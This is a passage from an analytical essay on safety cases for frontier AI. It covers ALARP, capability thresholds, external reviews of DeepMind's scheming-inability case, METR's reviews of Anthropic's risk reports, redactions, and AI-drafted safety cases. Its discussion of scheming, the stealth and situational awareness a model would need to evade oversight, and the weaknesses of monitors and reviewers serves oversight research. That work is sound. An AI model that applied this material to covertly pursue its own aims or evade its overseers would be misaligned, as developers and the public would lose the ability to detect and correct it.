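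A developer can still make an inability argument where it thinks a model falls short. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty". If the next model can replace those experts, the company will need a different argument, and it would do well to draft one now.

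### No agreed test of tolerable risk

Haddon-Cave's definition of a risk case cannot be applied to AI unchanged, because it requires somebody to confirm that the risks are ALARP. British engineers can attempt this because they have a rough idea of how much risk is too much. The Health and Safety Executive has long suggested a limit of one in 1,000 a year for a worker's risk of death and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. Engineers also have established good practice to compare their work with, and accident records that help them estimate how much a precaution reduces risk.

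Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements, but they still suggest ALARP as a way to deal with catastrophic risk. They point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of destroying humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because a company can stop adding precautions when more would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to reducing it, so the company could never stop adding precautions.

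Finite numbers do not solve the problem if nobody can estimate them. Suppose a company's model has a one in a million chance each year of killing a million people, and a new safeguard would halve that chance for £20 million a year. On average, the safeguard would save half a life a year. At £2 million per life, roughly the value British officials use, the benefit would be £1 million a year, so the company could reasonably call the cost grossly disproportionate. If the chance is really one in 10,000, the safeguard would save an average of 50 lives a year, worth £100 million, and the company should clearly buy it. Current tests cannot distinguish these two cases.

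Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit because they thought that attaching one to test results would suggest more rigour than was achievable. They preferred the vaguer claim of "no unacceptable risk". That claim is honest, but it leaves the developer to decide what risk is acceptable unless someone else does.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A company can use a threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but not to determine how much risk remains once they are in place. Companies also set their own thresholds and can move them. Anthropic's August report includes sections on updated thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research.

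The law does not settle how much risk is acceptable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a minimum severity but no maximum probability. Large developers choose their own thresholds and must publish them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for companies to define their own criteria for accepting a risk.

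Until there is an agreed test for whether frontier AI risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a developer that declares its risks ALARP is relying on the credibility the term has in industries with such a test. It would be more accurate to name the person who accepted each risk, the safeguards that person rejected and the reasons, so that an outsider could at least disagree with those decisions.

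### The danger of an excuse

A risk case could make it too easy to release a dangerous model. A safety case fails if the developer can't argue convincingly that the model is safe enough, and under Buhl and colleagues' approach everyone should then assume that it isn't. A risk case has no such obvious point of failure, because a company can always describe a risk, list some controls and go ahead with the release.

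Critics can point to Anthropic's recent history. In 2026 it adopted a new version of its safety policy, which includes the periodic Risk Reports. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and that the new policy's fundamental principle was flexibility. When the company raised its misalignment rating in August, Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released its next model, with the higher rating in the system card.

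Releasing the model may still have been the right decision. "Low" could be an acceptable level of risk, and Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, a more powerful internal model. But a rating can't show that a release was justified unless the company has said beforehand which rating would prevent it. The Nimrod team's rating of H73 had the same defect, since discussion ended once the team rated the hazard "Tolerable", and nobody had to say what would have been intolerable.

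The critics' argument is weaker as a defence of the traditional safety case. A developer under pressure to release can write a misleading argument that its model is safe or a complacent list of risks, and BAE Systems and the IPT produced something close to both. The more useful remedy is to give each serious risk a stopping condition. For the cyber entry above, a developer might commit to withdrawing the model if an independent team gets past its safeguards in more than one of 100 attempts. The number would be somewhat arbitrary at first, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its commitment.

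## Who should write and who should challenge an AI safety case

A stopping condition is only useful if someone other than the developer can tell when the developer has reached it. AI companies already write their own safety documents, so on authorship they satisfy the "home-grown" principle far better than the Ministry of Defence did in 2005. The people who write these documents can rerun a test or question the person who built a filter. They know the systems first-hand, whereas Haddon-Cave accused the ministry's consultants of never having seen what they were writing about.

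An employee whose company has spent heavily on a model, and who may own shares in that company, has at least as strong a motive as a consultant to find the model's risks acceptable. Haddon-Cave's plan limited this problem by moving responsibility for safety cases from the manufacturer to the armed forces, whose crews had to fly the aircraft, and by putting the regulator in separate premises. A frontier AI developer typically builds the model, runs it, decides when to release it and writes the safety case. This is as if BAE Systems had owned the Nimrod fleet, employed the crews and signed its own clearance to fly. If developers follow the "home-grown" principle without the rest of the plan, they end up vouching for their own products, which is roughly what Haddon-Cave was trying to stop.

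Having an outsider write the safety case would not help much, because the outsider would know less and the company's engineers would miss the understanding that comes from doing the analysis. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommend that the developer write the case and take responsibility for it, even though they found serious gaps in a case that a developer had written. The harder problem is finding people who know enough to contradict the author and are free to do so.

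### Who are the crews and mechanics?

Haddon-Cave wanted front-line staff to have "a major role", and several groups could fill it in AI. Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are more like test pilots than ordinary crews. They know how the model behaves under attack but not necessarily how it behaves in ordinary use. Monitoring staff are closer to mechanics, because they see how often a filter fails and how many alerts nobody has time to read. Businesses that build products on a model know which tools they have connected to it. Users see more of its everyday behaviour than anyone, but there are far too many of them to consult in a meeting.

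If AI speeds up AI research so much that people lose track of it, the developer's own researchers should be among the first to notice, because they use the models every day, as a crew uses its aircraft. Anthropic surveyed its staff about this danger for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

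Small samples are a weakness here. If 20 people all answer "no", up to about 14% of their colleagues could still have said "yes", at 95% confidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Vague questions are no better. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the computers to run it. A mechanic can give a more helpful answer about whether a particular pipe still has its insulation than about whether the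 aircraft is in good shape.

Sir Clive Loader's other reason for involving crews, that they have "the greatest personal interest" in safety, applies less well to AI. A Nimrod's crew flew in the aircraft, so an unsafe one put their own lives at risk. If a model helped somebody cause a catastrophe, the developer's staff would be in no more danger than everybody else, and their jobs depend on selling the model. Staff can contribute the kind of knowledge that crews had, but they have less motive to speak up, so outside challenge is more important than it was for the RAF.

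### The outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. It dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Phuong's team argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, a basic understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. They argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

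Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The authors were affiliated with SaferAI, the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, and City St George's, University of London. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise relied on published documents.

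The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was unsafe. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and weighed the test evidence. It also wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's reliance on tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its failure to consider how the organisation worked.

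Many of the gaps the reviewers found were in how DeepMind described its claims. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of a single incident causing over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools and software around it. The published case had no structured hazard log. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release or whether it was only research.

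Barrett and colleagues also challenged DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

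Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike example refutes the claim. Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant people who intend harm, whom colleagues may be more likely to notice. DeepMind would need evidence for that narrower claim. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples behind the original claim, only a short analogy with human employees.

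The reviewers thought the test results gave "moderate" support for saying that the model lacked exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak" support for saying that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. Inability arguments are usually weaker for real use than for the tests, and this weakness gets worse with time. DeepMind expected the safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. During those months its engineers would be trying to make the next model better at planning and at understanding its situation, because customers want both.

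The review has limits too, because the team judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be unfair to a research paper. The team acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the field, and it praised DeepMind for setting out an explicit argument that outsiders could examine. Publishing that argument gave the reviewers much more to criticise than a reassuring paragraph would have.

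The time a review takes is not a strong objection to doing one. Six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks. Many of the problems were apparent on first reading, at least to the team as a whole, and the reviewers said that with closer contact they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. A developer could get a good part of the benefit from a few days of criticism before it finishes writing its safety case.

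### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much better access to Anthropic than Barrett's team had to DeepMind. For a review of an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic therefore has internal challengers, which the Nimrod team lacked, although these challengers work for the same management as the people who wrote the report.

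On 5 November 2026 METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

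*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, though still significant. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

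METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the indicator had a similar margin of error, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but METR's criticism is fair because the wording left out how close the guess was to the threshold. As with the Nimrod, the mistake made things look safer than they were. However, Anthropic did share its doubts with the reviewer, and the public learned of them only because an outsider had read both versions.

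The second document was METR's own investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

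Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met its threshold, citing the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

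METR's terms varied between projects. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted that Anthropic could veto publication. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests, and Anthropic could edit the draft.

| METR's work, published in autumn 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
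|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section | The internal version of the August report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Review of the section on automated research | The private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's own assessment | Internal data and interviews | Same right; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
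| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could edit the draft; METR approved the final text |

METR took no payment for its assessment, but it still depends on Anthropic for access, which the company can refuse next time. A reviewer in that position might soften a criticism without meaning to. METR's published disagreements suggest that this has not happened much, but the arrangement relies on the character of the people involved.

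A regulator with legal powers would not need a company's consent to review its models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The RAF could not have declined an audit by the Military Aviation Authority. METR has shown that one assessor can examine several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But taking part was voluntary, and METR had no power to order changes.

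### Redaction and access

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers go faster. In a letter of 4 December to a House of Commons committee (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), the company's head of UK and Ireland also called the material commercially sensitive and refused to give MPs the full report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

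If the danger is that AI research is accelerating, it makes sense to redact information that could accelerate it further. But a company that cared only about profit would also want to keep such information from its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a given redaction.

Haddon-Cave's "accessible" principle can be met without publication, since his complaint was that the crews and mechanics who needed the safety case could not get access to it. For AI, the people who need the evidence are those who can act on it, and the redactions keep it from most of them. METR has read the evidence but has no power to delay a model, and MPs, who can question ministers and change the law, are not able to read it. Apart from Anthropic's own leaders, hardly anyone can both read the evidence and act on it.

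The redactions also make METR's conclusion difficult to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public report concentrates on benchmark estimates, while much of what METR relied on most is hidden. A critic could refute the benchmark analysis, and METR could truthfully reply that it had better reasons for its conclusion. METR's team was not unanimous, and readers cannot judge whether the dissenters were right.

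As a compromise on confidential evidence, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. METR's report partly does this, with a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. A conclusion this important should also have more than one reviewer.

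Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied to White the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right in principle, since MPs do not build rival models. The remaining objection is that every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which Anthropic could reduce by letting a few people with the right expertise read the report on its premises.

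### When a model can write the safety case

Language models can now draft much of a safety case, which could bring back paper safety at a lower cost than before. In the earlier example, a page that costs £500 to write and check is worth including only if it has more than a one in 2,000 chance of preventing a £1 million delay. If a model drafts the page and somebody glances over it for £5, the threshold falls to one in 200,000, so many more pages qualify. Each page still takes just as long to read. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read a 10,000-page safety case.

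Fluent AI-written text also hides the signs that used to reveal a bad safety case. Haddon-Cave could spot padding and copied templates, but a model can write an original-sounding paragraph about every hazard, including those nobody has investigated. The British nuclear regulator's new requirement that operators say where they have used AI is a sensible start, but readers also need to know which claims a person has checked.

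Reviewers can use the same tools. Barrett's team found, among other problems, that the main claim in DeepMind's diagram was much broader than the claim in its text. A language model could look for that kind of inconsistency in minutes. It could also list undefined terms, or compare a stated leak rate with 20 years of maintenance records. If it raised 200 objections to a safety case and only ten were sound, an engineer who spent 15 minutes on each objection would need 50 hours to find the ten, a small fraction of four person-months. The danger is that the safety case's author would use another model to produce 200 plausible replies, and that both sides would stop reading the objections and replies.

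Researchers could test whether a model helps reviewers by planting known errors in safety cases and counting the errors they find with and without its help. They would need to vary which model wrote the text, because a model may overlook the same problems when it reviews a case as when it writes one, which nuclear inspectors would call a common cause failure.

A developer that relies on a model's judgment to show that the model is trustworthy has assumed what it set out to prove. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This is less worrying, because a person can rerun a calculation and get the same answer.

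AI reviewers may be most useful for inspecting the system itself. Reading documents would not have revealed missing insulation on a Nimrod, because somebody had to inspect the aircraft. At an AI company, much of what needs inspecting is settings and logs, which software can examine directly and continuously. A nightly automated check of the live settings against the list of safeguards could have revealed within a day that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors.
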